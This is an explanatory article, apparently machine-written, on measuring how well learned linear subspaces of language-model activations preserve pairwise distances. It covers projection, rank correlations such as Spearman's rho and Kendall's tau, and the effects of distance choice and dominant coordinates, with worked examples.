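# Measuring how well learned linear subspaces preserve distances between neural activations

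## What does it mean for a subspace to preserve distances?

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, computes a new list from it and passes that to the next layer. In a language model, every token (a word or a piece of a word) has its own list at every layer. Researchers call this list an activation. An activation has 1,024 numbers in BERT-large, a language model that much of the early work on this topic examined, and 2,048 or more in larger models.

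A list of 1,024 numbers is also a point in a space with 1,024 axes, just as two numbers fix a point on a map. The distance formula taught in school still applies, so the distance between two points comes from subtracting their lists number by number, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. A thousand inputs give a thousand points, with 499,500 distances between pairs of them. The distance matrix is the table of all these distances.

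A cloud of activations in 1,024 dimensions is hard to study whole, and most of the information in it is irrelevant to any one question, so researchers keep a few directions and drop the rest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, traces the practice back at least to 1991, when Elman reduced the internal states of a small network to follow them through a sentence, word by word. Dropping directions always risks losing information. Distance preservation concerns one possible loss, which is that inputs far apart in the full space may end up close together in the reduced one, so that a picture of the reduced space misleads about the full one.

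### Projection, and why it can only shrink

A subspace is a line, a plane or the equivalent in more dimensions that passes through the origin of the activation space. It need not line up with individual neurons. An orthogonal projection moves each activation to the nearest point in the subspace by discarding the part of the activation at right angles to the subspace.

Suppose a toy network has two numbers per activation, and four inputs give A = (0, 0), B = (3, 4), C = (2, 1) and D = (4, −3). The subspace is the line along the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). An activation's dot product with this vector gives its position along the line. For C, this is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so C lands at the point (1.2, 1.6). Similarly, A lands at position 0, B at 5, and D at 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0, the same point as A.

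| Pair | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
| A–C | 2.24 | 2 |
| B–C | 3.16 | 3 |
| C–D | 4.47 | 2 |
| A–B | 5 | 5 |
| A–D | 5 | 0 |
| B–D | 7.07 | 5 |

The distance between A and B stays the same because A–B runs along the line, while the distance between A and D drops to zero because A–D is perpendicular to it. The other four distances shrink but stay above zero, so no distance increases.

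That last fact holds in any number of dimensions, and the reason is Pythagoras. Write P for the projection and x − y for the difference between two activations. The part that P keeps and the part that it discards meet at a right angle, so

‖x − y‖² = ‖P(x − y)‖² + ‖(x − y) − P(x − y)‖².

The last term is a square and cannot be negative, so the projected distance never exceeds the original. Breger, Orlando and colleagues (2019), in *On Orthogonal Projections for Dimension Reduction*, state the same bound and point out what it permits: two close but distinct points can collapse onto one. (They also subtract the average activation before projecting. This shifts the whole cloud at once and leaves every distance as it was.)

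If a subspace shrinks every distance by the same factor, near pairs are still near and far pairs are still far. The distances only need to keep their relative sizes. In the toy example they do not, because A–D was one of the longer distances and is now the shortest. The usual measure is a rank correlation, most often Spearman's rho, which scores from −1 to 1 how closely two lists put the same items in the same order. Papers often report a different number, the variance explained, which is the share of the activations' total spread around their mean that lies in the subspace. The line in the example explains about half the variance.

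Many studies fit a matrix B to the activations and measure distances after multiplying by it. Unlike a projection, such a matrix can stretch distances as well as shrink them. *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020) splits B into three steps: a rotation, a separate scaling of each rotated dimension, and another rotation. The final rotation cannot affect distances, so only the choice of directions and the scaling factor for each one matter. A factor of 0 discards the direction, a factor of 1 leaves it unchanged, and a factor of 3 triples every difference along it. Suppose B scales the toy example's line by 0.1 and the direction at right angles to it by 10. Then A–D grows from 5 to 50 and A–B shrinks from 5 to 0.5, although B discards no direction.

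"The probe's subspace" may therefore mean either the directions that B keeps, with distances measured by plain projection, or those directions together with B's scaling factors. The two meanings can give quite different distance matrices.

The rotation matters too. Limisiewicz and Mareček fitted BERT-large activations to the distances between words in a grammatical tree. Rescaling the original neuron axes alone gave distances that had a rank correlation of about 0.51 with the true ones, and rotating the activations first raised this to 0.84. The relevant directions evidently combined many neurons.

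### Where the subspaces come from

Researchers learn subspaces in four main ways.

- Principal component analysis picks perpendicular directions one after another, each holding as much of the remaining variance as possible, and the subspace consists of the first few.
- A supervised probe or regression fits a linear map from the activations to labels that the researcher supplies, such as dates or grammatical relations, and the subspace consists of the directions that the map uses.
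- An unsupervised objective needs no labels: Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, rotate the activation space and cut it into blocks so that, within each block, every activation lies as close as possible to its nearest neighbour.
- The leading directions of a weight matrix come from the trained network itself, as when Xu, in *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, compared a layer's distances with a subspace of the unembedding, the final linear map from the last activation to a score (a logit) for each possible next token.

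These four methods each optimise something different, so the subspaces they find can have little in common, even at the same layer and with the same size. None is guaranteed to preserve the distance matrix, so this has to be measured.

### Why look at distances at all?

Later layers receive information about an input only through its activation (in a language model, through the activations of all its tokens). If two inputs produce nearly the same activation, the rest of the network will, other things equal, process them in nearly the same way. So a distance matrix is a rough record of which inputs the network processes similarly, and researchers can compute it without first deciding what any direction means. It also lets them compare networks whose activations differ in size, because a distance matrix for the same thousand sentences has a thousand rows whether each activation has 512 numbers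 or 8,192.

Distances are also attractive because they do not depend on the choice of axes. Barez and colleagues note that no operation singles out the neuron axes in a transformer's residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. Rotating the space changes the activations' coordinates but not the distances between them. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists the changes that preserve Euclidean distances: reordering the neurons, rotating, reflecting, and shifting all activations by the same amount. Uniform scaling multiplies all distances by one factor, so it preserves their order.

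The list leaves out a large class of changes. Suppose someone multiplies one neuron's activation by 10 and divides the next layer's weights on that neuron by 10. The network computes exactly what it did before, but many distances between its activations have changed. Picozzi (2026) argues in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* that any invertible linear change of an activation space leaves behaviour untouched if later weights undo it, but can alter Euclidean distances. On this view, behaviour fixes only the distances between the model's output probabilities.

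Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Klabunde and colleagues report the argument that a similarity measure should ignore all invertible linear changes because the next layer could reverse them. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) argues that a measure should ignore only rotation and uniform scaling, partly because the other changes affect training. Another reason is that a measure which ignores all invertible linear changes treats all full-rank sets of activations as equivalent when each activation has more numbers than the sample has inputs.

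Across ten models of several architectures, Picozzi compared how each pair of models ranked the same pairs of texts by distance. The average rank correlation was 0.88 for distances between output probabilities and 0.62 for distances between mid-layer activations. These results suggest that training constrains activation distances, but considerably less than it constrains output distances. A preservation score describes the activations of one trained network, and a second network with identical behaviour could score differently.

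### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A paper that says a subspace "captures the geometry" of a model may be answering any of these:

- (a) Does the subspace keep the distances of the full space? To find out, compare the distance matrix before projection with the one after it.
- (b) Do distances in the subspace match a target structure, meaning a set of distances that comes from outside the model? Here the full space's distances do not enter into the comparison.
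- (c) Do the kept distances matter for what the model outputs? No comparison of distance matrices within the activation space can settle this. It takes a look at the predictions, usually by altering activations inside the subspace and recording what changes.

A good score on one does not imply a good score on another, and (a) and (b) can even conflict directly. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for parse trees, which are branching diagrams of how the words in a sentence group together. In the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food," the words "store" and "was" are adjacent, but the chef is the one out of food. In the tree, "chef" is one step from "was", while "store" is four steps away. Hewitt and Manning found linear maps of the activations of BERT and an older model, ELMo, after which squared distances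 between words approximate these step counts.

*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, the blog post that accompanies the paper, explains why a map is needed. A network has to encode much besides syntax, so distance over the whole activation may not reflect the tree, and in the post's illustration it does not. If a projection kept all distances in their original order, its rank correlation with the tree would be the same as the full space's. Any subspace that matches the tree better than the full space does must therefore have reordered some pairs, and a syntax probe with a perfect score on (a) would be no improvement on the full space.

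A match with a target structure also does not show that the model uses that structure. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* acknowledges that a probe tests whether a structure is present in a form the probe can extract, which is a narrower question than what the model has learned. Barez and colleagues likewise hold that probes generally do not give causal evidence without interventions on the activations.

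A small experiment shows how much (a) and (c) can differ. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple network that learned to report two yes-or-no features of its input, one easy (a linear function of the input) and one hard (a highly nonlinear function). It reported both perfectly, even on inputs it had not seen in training, and it read both from its second-to-last layer in the same way. Yet the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance at that layer and the hard one for about 5%. In the top principal components, the inputs cluster clearly by the easy feature but not by the hard one. A subspace containing only those components could therefore get a fairly good preservation score while losing the hard feature.

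Conversely, tiny distances can decide the output. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026), a revised version of the work on the unembedding mentioned above, gives the example "She poured the milk into the ___", where "cup" and "glass" may both be likely. Raising both logits by the same large amount doesn't change which word is more likely, but a much smaller change in the difference between them can. In ten open-weight language models, Xu altered the last activation along the directions that the unembedding amplifies least. These changes moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but on average they changed the predicted probabilities several times as much. A subspace made of such directions could do badly on (a) and still contain much of what determines the next word.

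Huang and Hahn examined question (c) using their own subspaces in GPT-2 Small. Earlier work had already traced how this language model does certain tasks. For each subspace in turn, they replaced the part of an activation inside it with the corresponding part from a different input. If a single subspace holds a given piece of information, such as which word came before, swapping that one should produce nearly all of the effect. On a scale where higher means more concentrated, their subspaces averaged 0.71 over five tests. Subspaces of the same sizes built from principal components reached 0.38 at best, and random ones 0.21.

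## How is preservation measured with rank correlation?

Comparing the distances before projection with those after it by rank correlation takes six steps:

1. Pick one layer and one token position, run the inputs through the network and record one activation for each.
2. Split the inputs into two parts and fit the subspace on one of them.
3. Project the n activations of the other, held-out part onto the subspace.
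4. Compute the n(n − 1)/2 distances between the held-out activations in the full space, and again in the subspace, listing the pairs in the same order both times.
5. Replace each distance by its rank within its own list, so that the shortest gets rank 1. Equal distances share the average of the ranks they occupy.
6. Correlate the two lists of ranks.

The lists include only the distances above the diagonal of the distance matrix. The entries below the diagonal repeat these distances, and the diagonal holds each activation's distance to itself, which is always zero. Including those zeros would inflate the correlation.

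Step 1 involves several choices, including what text to put around each word. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) studied 5,000 common English nouns in eight language models. A noun needs surrounding text to have a useful activation, so they tried four kinds: 50 ordinary sentences containing the noun, with the activations averaged; the question "What is the meaning of the word" followed by the noun; and the instructions for two word-association tasks. They compared each layer's similarities between nouns with the words that the same model picked as most related. Agreement peaked about 72% of the way through the network with the averaged sentences, and at around 30% with the other three. A layer therefore has no single distance matrix for a set of words, and a preservation score means little unless the layer, token position and prompt are reported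 with it.

The split in step 2 guards against scores that are high only because the subspace was fitted to the same activations it is scored on. Any hundred activations, however many numbers each one has, fit in a flat space of 99 dimensions, just as any three points lie in a plane, so their first 99 principal components preserve all the distances among them perfectly. This is true even of random numbers, so a perfect score on those activations doesn't show how well the subspace preserves distances among new ones.

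The split also has to separate inputs, not just pairs. If pair A–B is used for fitting and pair A–C for testing, the activation of A influences both. When Schiekiera and colleagues fitted a regression to predict similarities between activations, they avoided this problem by splitting the nouns 80/20 and forming pairs only within each part. The 1,000 test nouns still gave 499,500 pairs.

### Spearman's rho

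Write rᵢ for the rank of pair i before projection, sᵢ for its rank afterwards, and r̄ and s̄ for the average ranks. Spearman's rho is

ρ = Σ(rᵢ − r̄)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(rᵢ − r̄)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²].

Spearman's ρ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation applied to the ranks of the distances rather than to the distances. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) defines ρ the same way, and the definition holds even when some distances are equal. Many textbooks give a shortcut, ρ = 1 − 6Σ(rᵢ − sᵢ)² / (N³ − N), where N is the number of pairs, not the number of inputs (*Explainable Iterative Data Visualization Refinement via an LLM Agent*, 2026). The shortcut applies only when there are no ties (*Faithful-Patchscopes*, 2026).

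Four activations with two numbers each can show how the score behaves: E = (−10, −1), F = (−10, 1), G = (10, −1) and H = (10, 1). E and F form a tight group on the left, and G and H form another on the right. One candidate subspace is the horizontal axis, which keeps only the first number of each activation. Another is the vertical axis, which keeps only the second.

| Pair | Full distance | Rank | Horizontal distance | Rank | Vertical distance | Rank |
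|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E–F | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| G–H | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| E–G | 20 | 3.5 | 20 | 4.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| F–H | 20 | 3.5 | 20 | 4.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| E–H | 20.10 | 5.5 | 20 | 4.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| F–G | 20.10 | 5.5 | 20 | 4.5 | 2 | 4.5 |

The average rank is 3.5 in every list. Subtracting it from the full-space ranks leaves −2, −2, 0, 0, 2, 2, and subtracting it from the horizontal ranks leaves −2, −2, 1, 1, 1, 1. The products of the paired values add up to 4 + 4 + 0 + 0 + 2 + 2 = 12. The squared values add up to 16 for the full space and 12 for the horizontal axis, so ρ = 12/√(16 × 12) ≈ 0.87.

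For the vertical axis, the differences from the average are 1, 1, −2, −2, 1, 1. The products are −2, −2, 0, 0, 2 and 2, which cancel out, so ρ = 0. (The shortcut formula would give 0.89 and 0.20 here. With N = 4, the number of activations, it would give −1.8 for the vertical axis, which is not a possible correlation.)

The horizontal axis scores 0.87 even though it merges E with F and G with H, losing all differences within each group. The vertical axis preserves the distances within each group exactly but scores 0, because it merges E with G and F with H.

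The horizontal axis falls 0.13 short of a perfect score only because it makes the distances of 20 and 20.10 among the other four pairs equal, although they originally differed by just half a percent. Reducing the two shortest distances to zero doesn't lower the score, because they are still the two shortest.

### Kendall's tau, and what to do about ties

Kendall's tau starts from the same two lists but compares the distances two at a time. If E–F is shorter than E–G both before and after projection, that comparison counts as an agreement; if the order flips, it counts as a disagreement. The simplest version, tau-a, is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the total number of comparisons. Six distances give 15 comparisons. For the horizontal axis, 8 are agreements, none are disagreements and 7 involve a tie in at least one list, so tau-a is 8/15, or 0.53. For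 the vertical axis, 4 are agreements and 4 are disagreements, so tau-a is 0.

Kendall's tau is usually lower than Spearman's rho on the same data, so a tau of 0.6 in one paper does not necessarily indicate worse preservation than a rho of 0.75 in another. De Paepe and De Cruz (2024), in *DIRESA, a distance-preserving nonlinear dimension reduction technique based on regularized autoencoders*, used several methods to compress the states of a simplified weather model from three numbers to two, and reported both measures of how well each method kept the order of a state's 50 shortest distances. UMAP, a nonlinear method, averaged 0.751 in rho and 0.603 in tau, while principal components averaged 0.889 and 0.834.

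The choice between them matters most when the target structure contains many ties. Parse trees have many ties because their distances are whole numbers of steps. A ten-word sentence, for example, has 45 pairs of words but at most nine different distances. In such cases, rho can favour a vague prediction over a detailed one that is mostly right.

Suppose the true order of six measured distances, from shortest to longest, is a, b, c, d, f, e. A detailed structure predicts a, b, c, d, e, f, which reverses only the last two. A coarse structure predicts just three levels, with a and b tied for shortest, c and d tied in the middle, and e and f tied for longest. The detailed structure makes three predictions that the coarse one does not (a before b, c before d, e before f), and the first two are correct.

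| Score | Detailed structure | Coarse structure |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 0.943 | 0.956 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.867 | 0.894 |
| Kendall's tau-a | 0.867 | 0.800 |
| rho-a | 0.943 | 0.914 |

Rho and tau-b are both higher for the coarse structure. Tau-b is a version of Kendall's tau that shrinks the denominator to allow for ties, and some statistical software computes it by default. Tau-a is lower for the coarse structure, because a tied comparison adds nothing to the numerator but still counts in the denominator. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend tau-a for this reason whenever some candidate structures predict ties and others do not. Where no candidate predicts ties, they consider Spearman's rho a good alternative, and it is much faster to compute.

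The last row of the table is a more recent compromise. Rho-a is the value that Spearman's rho would take on average if someone broke every tie at random, and it has a direct formula:

ρₐ = 12Σrᵢsᵢ / (N³ − N) − 3(N + 1)/(N − 1).

rsatoolbox's *Comparing RDMs*, the documentation of a Python package for comparing distance matrices, now recommends rho-a over tau-a because of its speed. Both have a drawback, which is that ties put a perfect score out of reach. In the four-activation example, the full distance matrix compared with itself gets a tau-a of only 0.8. A researcher who uses either score on a parse tree should therefore work out the highest value that the tree allows.

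None of this usually matters when comparing a layer with its own projection. Activations are decimals with many digits, so two distances are almost never exactly equal unless the sample contains duplicates, and plain rho is fine.

### Why ranks and not the distances themselves

A projection multiplies each distance by the cosine of the angle between the subspace and the line that joins the two activations. This factor differs from pair to pair and depends heavily on how many directions the subspace has. For example, keeping 10 random directions out of 1,000 shrinks a typical distance to about a tenth of its length. A score that compared raw lengths would mostly measure this overall shrinkage, which is already expected.

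Dividing by an average shrinkage factor would fix that only if all pairs shrank by about the same factor, and often they don't. Suppose every pair of activations is 3 units apart in the directions that the subspace leaves out, so only the distance inside the subspace varies from pair to pair. By the Pythagorean theorem, a distance of 3.2 then falls to 1.1, a distance of 5 falls to 4, and a distance of 10 falls to 9.5. The shortest distance loses about two thirds of its length and the longest only about a twentieth, but rho is exactly 1 because the order is the same.

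Rho does not change under any rescaling that preserves the order of the distances. Squaring the distances, as Hewitt and Manning did for parse trees, therefore leaves rho the same, but it would change Pearson's correlation computed on the distances themselves. The drawback is that ranks do not reflect the size of a gap, so the step from 20 to 20.10 in the example counted as much as the step from 2 to 20.

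Statisticians and psychologists used this score long before anyone applied it to language models. *"Normalized Stress" is Not Normalized* (Smelser, Miller and Kobourov, 2024) traces it to the psychologist Roger Shepard's 1962 work. Researchers who draw high-dimensional data as flat maps still plot every distance in the data against the matching distance on the map. They call this plot a Shepard diagram, and they call the Spearman correlation between the two sets of distances the Shepard goodness score.

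### Representational similarity analysis

Interpretability researchers mostly borrowed the method from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, wanted to test computational models of vision against brain scans, but nobody knows which artificial unit in a model should correspond to which of the thousands of small volumes of brain tissue in a scan. So they showed the same pictures to people and to the models, computed a matrix of dissimilarities between the pictures for each person and model, and compared the matrices. *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues, 2025) connects this to an older idea from psychology called second-order isomorphism, which holds that the relations among mental representations should mirror the relations among the things they represent, though a representation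 of a square need not itself be square.

Nili and colleagues explain that neuroscientists compare the matrices by rank because brain scanners record neural activity indirectly. The scanner's signal may be a nonlinear function of that activity, so even a correct model of the brain might predict only the order of the dissimilarities, not their sizes.

To measure distance preservation, a researcher applies the same analysis to a layer and its projection instead of a brain and a model. Some of the original reasons for the method no longer apply. The activations are known exactly because they don't come from a scanner. Neuroscientists need special estimators because noise inflates distances, but a network with fixed weights produces the same activation each time it processes the same input. Researchers also don't need to work out which units correspond, since each projected activation comes from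 a known original. They are still interested in the relations between inputs, and ranks are still convenient because projection shrinks distances unevenly.

Even a random subspace will usually score above zero, because each full-space distance includes the projected distance. A positive correlation is therefore less informative here than it is between the matrices of a brain and a model, which are separate systems.

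### A use on a large language model

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, used rank correlation to test whether a model arranges concepts the same way in different contexts. (Ningyu Xu, the first author, is not the Xu who studied the unembedding.) They gave LLaMA3-70B, an open-weight model, descriptions of everyday objects and had it supply the word for each. Each prompt began with solved examples, each with a description, an arrow and the right word, and ended with a new description and an arrow. They kept the activation at this last arrow, in the second-to-last layer.

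For each number of solved examples in the prompt, they built a matrix of similarities between the concepts, then compared pairs of matrices by computing Spearman's rho between their upper triangles. The matrix from prompts with one example had a correlation of 0.800 with the matrix from prompts with 120 examples. With 24 examples, the correlation was 0.970, so the order of the similarities by then barely depended on the examples in the prompt, which were randomly selected each time.

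Over the same range, the share of words that the model got exactly right rose from 79.5% to 89.5%. The correlation between this accuracy and the similarity to the 120-example matrix was 0.976, but both quantities rise with the number of examples, so they would correlate strongly even if neither affected the other.

Xu and colleagues used Spearman's rho for two separate purposes. They used it to compare the matrices and, in place of distance, to measure how similar two activations are by ranking the thousands of numbers within each one. They also report results with cosine similarity.

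### Keeping the number of pairs manageable

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs. A thousand activations have 499,500 pairwise distances, 10,000 have about 50 million, and 100,000 have about 5 billion. At four bytes each, 5 billion distances take up 20 gigabytes, and the test needs two such lists, both sorted. Kendall's tau takes even more work if a program makes its comparisons one by one, because it compares pairs of distances, which means about 125 billion comparisons for a thousand activations.

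Most researchers therefore take a sample. They can do this in three ways, which are not quite equivalent.

- *Sample inputs.* *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise* (2023) suggests computing the score on a random subset of a very large dataset. This is the simplest option, but a thousand activations out of 100,000 may miss rare kinds of input altogether, and one unusual activation affects 999 of the distances.
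- *Sample pairs.* Drawing 499,500 pairs at random from the same 100,000 activations costs no more, and nearly every activation then takes part in about ten pairs. Schiekiera and colleagues did this with their nouns, using 500,000 of the 12.5 million possible pairs.
- *Sample anchors.* A researcher picks, say, 100 activations and computes the distance from each of them to all the others, which comes to about 10 million distances for 100,000 activations. The ranking can then take place separately for each anchor, with an average over anchors at the end. De Paepe and De Cruz averaged in this way, but used every test point as an anchor.

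Ranking distances separately for each anchor compares A–B with A–C but never with C–D. A subspace can therefore still get a perfect score if it shrinks all distances from A to a tenth and all distances from another anchor by only a little. Ranking all the pairs in one list would reveal the difference.

With half a million random pairs, the standard error is about 0.0014 by the usual formula for a correlation near zero, so the error from sampling pairs is not a serious concern. This figure only covers the error in estimating the score for all pairs in the same set of inputs. A different set of inputs could change the score by much more, and drawing more pairs from the original set does not reduce that uncertainty.

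Random pairs are also no use for studying nearest neighbours. A sample of 500,000 of the 12.5 million pairs has a 4% chance of including any given pair, so on average it includes only 0.2 of a noun's five nearest neighbours. Schiekiera and colleagues used the full matrix for their nearest-neighbour analysis.

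## How do the choice of distance and of score change the answer?

Researchers who run the rank-correlation test must choose how to measure the distance between two activations and how to compare the two lists of distances. Either choice can turn a score near 1 into a much lower one, even when the subspace stays the same.

### Euclidean, cosine and Mahalanobis distance

*Euclidean distance* is the straight-line distance used in the earlier examples. It depends on both the lengths of the activations and the angle between them, but moving the origin doesn't change it.

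*Cosine distance* is 1 − x·y / (‖x‖‖y‖), or one minus the cosine of the angle between activations x and y. It ranges from 0 when they point in the same direction to 2 when they point in opposite directions. It ignores their lengths but depends on the origin, because moving the origin changes the angle between them.

*Mahalanobis distance* is √[(x − y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − y)], where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each pair of coordinates varies together. It equals the Euclidean distance after whitening, which means rotating the activations onto their principal components and dividing each component by its standard deviation. Whitening gives every direction the same variance, so Mahalanobis distance does not depend on how widely the activations originally spread along each one.

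Suppose a layer's activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and three of these activations are J = (10, 1), K = (20, 2) and L = (10, 4).

| Pair | Euclidean | Cosine | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| J–K | 10.05 | 0 | 1.41 |
| J–L | 3 | 0.039 | 3 |
| K–L | 10.20 | 0.039 | 2.24 |

J and K point in the same direction, so their cosine distance is zero, but the straight-line distance between them is more than three times that between J and L. The pairs rank in a different order under each of the three distances.

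Projection can never lengthen a Euclidean distance, but it can increase a cosine distance. The activations (100, 1) and (100, −1) point in almost the same direction. Projecting them onto the second axis leaves 1 and −1, which point in opposite directions and have a cosine distance of 2, the largest possible. In a one-dimensional subspace, every cosine distance is either 0 or 2.

With Mahalanobis distance, a small subspace can hold only a small share of the average squared distance, because every direction contributes equally after whitening. In a layer with 1,000 directions, the first ten principal components hold 1% of it, even if they explain 90% of the variance. Mahalanobis distance also needs many more activations than coordinates. With 500 activations of 1,000 numbers each, Σ has no inverse. The usual workaround is to invert it only along the directions in which the sample varies, but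 this generally makes every pair exactly the same distance apart, so there is no ranking of distances for a subspace to preserve.

Athreya and Rosen (2025), in *HOLE*, made cosine distance the default for a tool that draws how clusters of activations form and merge, because networks encode meaning mainly in an activation's direction. They consider Euclidean distance appropriate where a layer bounds the lengths of activations, and Mahalanobis distance a way to account for correlated coordinates. They also argue that Euclidean distances become hard to tell apart in high dimensions, while cosine distances stay stable. This argument is weak because angles between random directions also bunch together, around 90 degrees, and for activations of equal length the two distances always rank pairs of activations in the same order.

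### When a few coordinates dominate

In many transformers, a few coordinates take much larger values than the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) called these rogue dimensions in *All Bark and No Bite*, a study of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, four language models with 768 numbers per activation. In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. In the two layers before that, a single coordinate accounted for about 99% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens.

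A coordinate that is large but constant would make all activations look similar without changing which pairs are closest. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also removed the largest coordinates, recomputed the distances and measured how much of the variation in the original distances the new ones explained. For Euclidean distance in layer 9 of GPT-2, the new distances explained only 0.2% of the variation after at most five of the 768 coordinates were removed. In layer 11, they explained 97%. In BERT, they explained more than 90% in every layer except 10 and 11, where they explained 76% and 43%. So Euclidean distance may reflect the whole activation in one layer and only a few coordinates in another layer of the same network.

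A coordinate that varies much more than the others can make a preservation score meaningless. Suppose a layer has 1,000 independent coordinates, one with a standard deviation of 100 and the rest with a standard deviation of 1. A subspace containing only the large coordinate has a rho above 0.99 with the full space, although it discards the other 999. If the researcher first divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, the same subspace scores about 0.02. Principal component analysis picks the large coordinate first, so its subspaces are especially likely to get a high score this way.

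The high score is misleading partly because the large coordinates are not always the ones that matter most to the model. Timkey and van Schijndel set coordinates to zero one at a time and recorded how much the predicted probabilities changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity barely changed the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. The large values often marked a full stop or the first token of the input.

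Newer models differ widely in how large their activations get. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activation values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but a maximum of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-7B. In models whose middle layers contain very large values, one or two principal components explain 50% to 90% of the variance, while in models without them it takes hundreds of components to explain as much.

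A single token or coordinate can inflate similarity scores. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), averaging the activations of all tokens gave a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for nearly any two words, including random pairs, because one token near the start dominated the average. The researchers fixed this by leaving out the first position. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) describes single coordinates in Gemma models that inflated the similarity between the directions for negation in different languages. To correct for this, the researchers set those coordinates to zero before comparing the directions.

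*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity measures on 19 models, using seven datasets of sentence pairs with known labels. In ten of the models, the variance was spread fairly evenly across directions, and the best alternative beat cosine similarity by 0.001 in rank correlation with the labels. In the other nine, a few directions held much of the variance, and the best alternative beat it by 0.055. The measures that did well on those nine models either compared the ranks of the coordinates within each activation or added up absolute differences instead of squared ones. Euclidean distance was slightly worse than cosine.

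Parupudi then removed the ten leading principal components from each model. In the nine concentrated models, this eliminated 87% of the alternatives' advantage, while removing ten random directions eliminated only 10%. In the other ten models, removing the leading components made cosine similarity slightly worse, apparently because they carried useful information. Routinely removing the leading components from every model is therefore a bad idea.

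A quick check is to compute the most variable coordinate's share of the total variance. Parupudi counted a model as concentrated if this share was above 1%. In GPT-2 it was 41%.

For layers that fail the check, Timkey and van Schijndel compared several remedies by how well the corrected similarities between words matched human ratings. Standardisation, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, was the most reliable. Subtracting the mean alone often helped cosine similarity, but it cannot change Euclidean distances. For a preservation test, it is better to standardise before fitting the subspace, so that both lists of distances come from the same rescaled activations. If standardising greatly lowers the score, a few coordinates were probably responsible for the original score.

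### Angle and length can carry different information

Cosine and Euclidean distance can also disagree because the lengths of activations vary for reasons unrelated to the model's next prediction. In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) ran sets of 1,000 Wikipedia passages through Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and took the activation of each passage's fourth-to-last token. At every layer, they measured the angle and Euclidean distance between each pair of activations, and compared both with how much the model's predicted probabilities differed for that pair.

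In roughly the last third of the layers, smaller angles went with more similar predictions. Euclidean distances showed no such relationship, and in some layers they had a negative correlation with the difference in predictions. The two measures are linked by

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2‖x‖‖y‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle, so the disagreement has to come from the lengths. When Haim and McNamee instead used the full stop that ended every passage, both measures tracked the predictions increasingly well with depth. Length was mainly a problem when the tokens differed.

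They also intervened on the activations while the models answered questions about which month comes a given number of months after another. In the late layers, turning the last token's activation towards the average direction for a different answer, without changing its length, shifted the models towards that answer. Changing only the length had almost no effect at any layer. One likely reason is that these models repeatedly rescale activations to a standard length, which preserves only their direction.

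These experiments cover three models of similar size and a few simple tasks, but they give a reason to use cosine distance for late layers if the aim is to preserve what determines the next token. In those layers, a subspace could score well on Euclidean distance mostly by preserving the activations' lengths.

At the input end of the network, the choice of distance may not matter. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, studied the vectors that Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B assign to words before any layer has processed them. They compared distances between these vectors with human ratings of how similar the words are, at hundreds of points during training. Their main measure ranked the coordinates within each vector, to guard against oversized coordinates. They got nearly identical results with Euclidean and cosine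 distance. This agrees with Timkey and van Schijndel's finding for the same stage of GPT-2 and BERT, where distances computed without the largest coordinates still explained more than 99% of the variation in the original distances.

### Most pairs are far apart

Whichever distance is used, a rank correlation over all pairs is a poor measure of how well a subspace preserves near neighbours. Among 1,000 activations, at most 10,000 of the 499,500 pairs (2%) join an activation to one of its ten nearest neighbours. If a subspace randomly shuffled the shortest 2% of distances among themselves and kept the rest in order, Spearman's rho would fall only to about 0.999992. In general, shuffling the shortest fraction f of the distances lowers rho by about f³, so shuffling the shorter half would still leave it at about 0.875.

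The weather study by De Paepe and De Cruz shows how large the difference can be. In addition to the three-variable weather model, they used a 36-variable model of the ocean and atmosphere and compressed its states to ten numbers. Principal components kept 96.3% of the variance. For each of 200 test states, they correlated its distances to all the others before compression with the same distances after compression. They then repeated this using only the 50 states nearest to it after compression.

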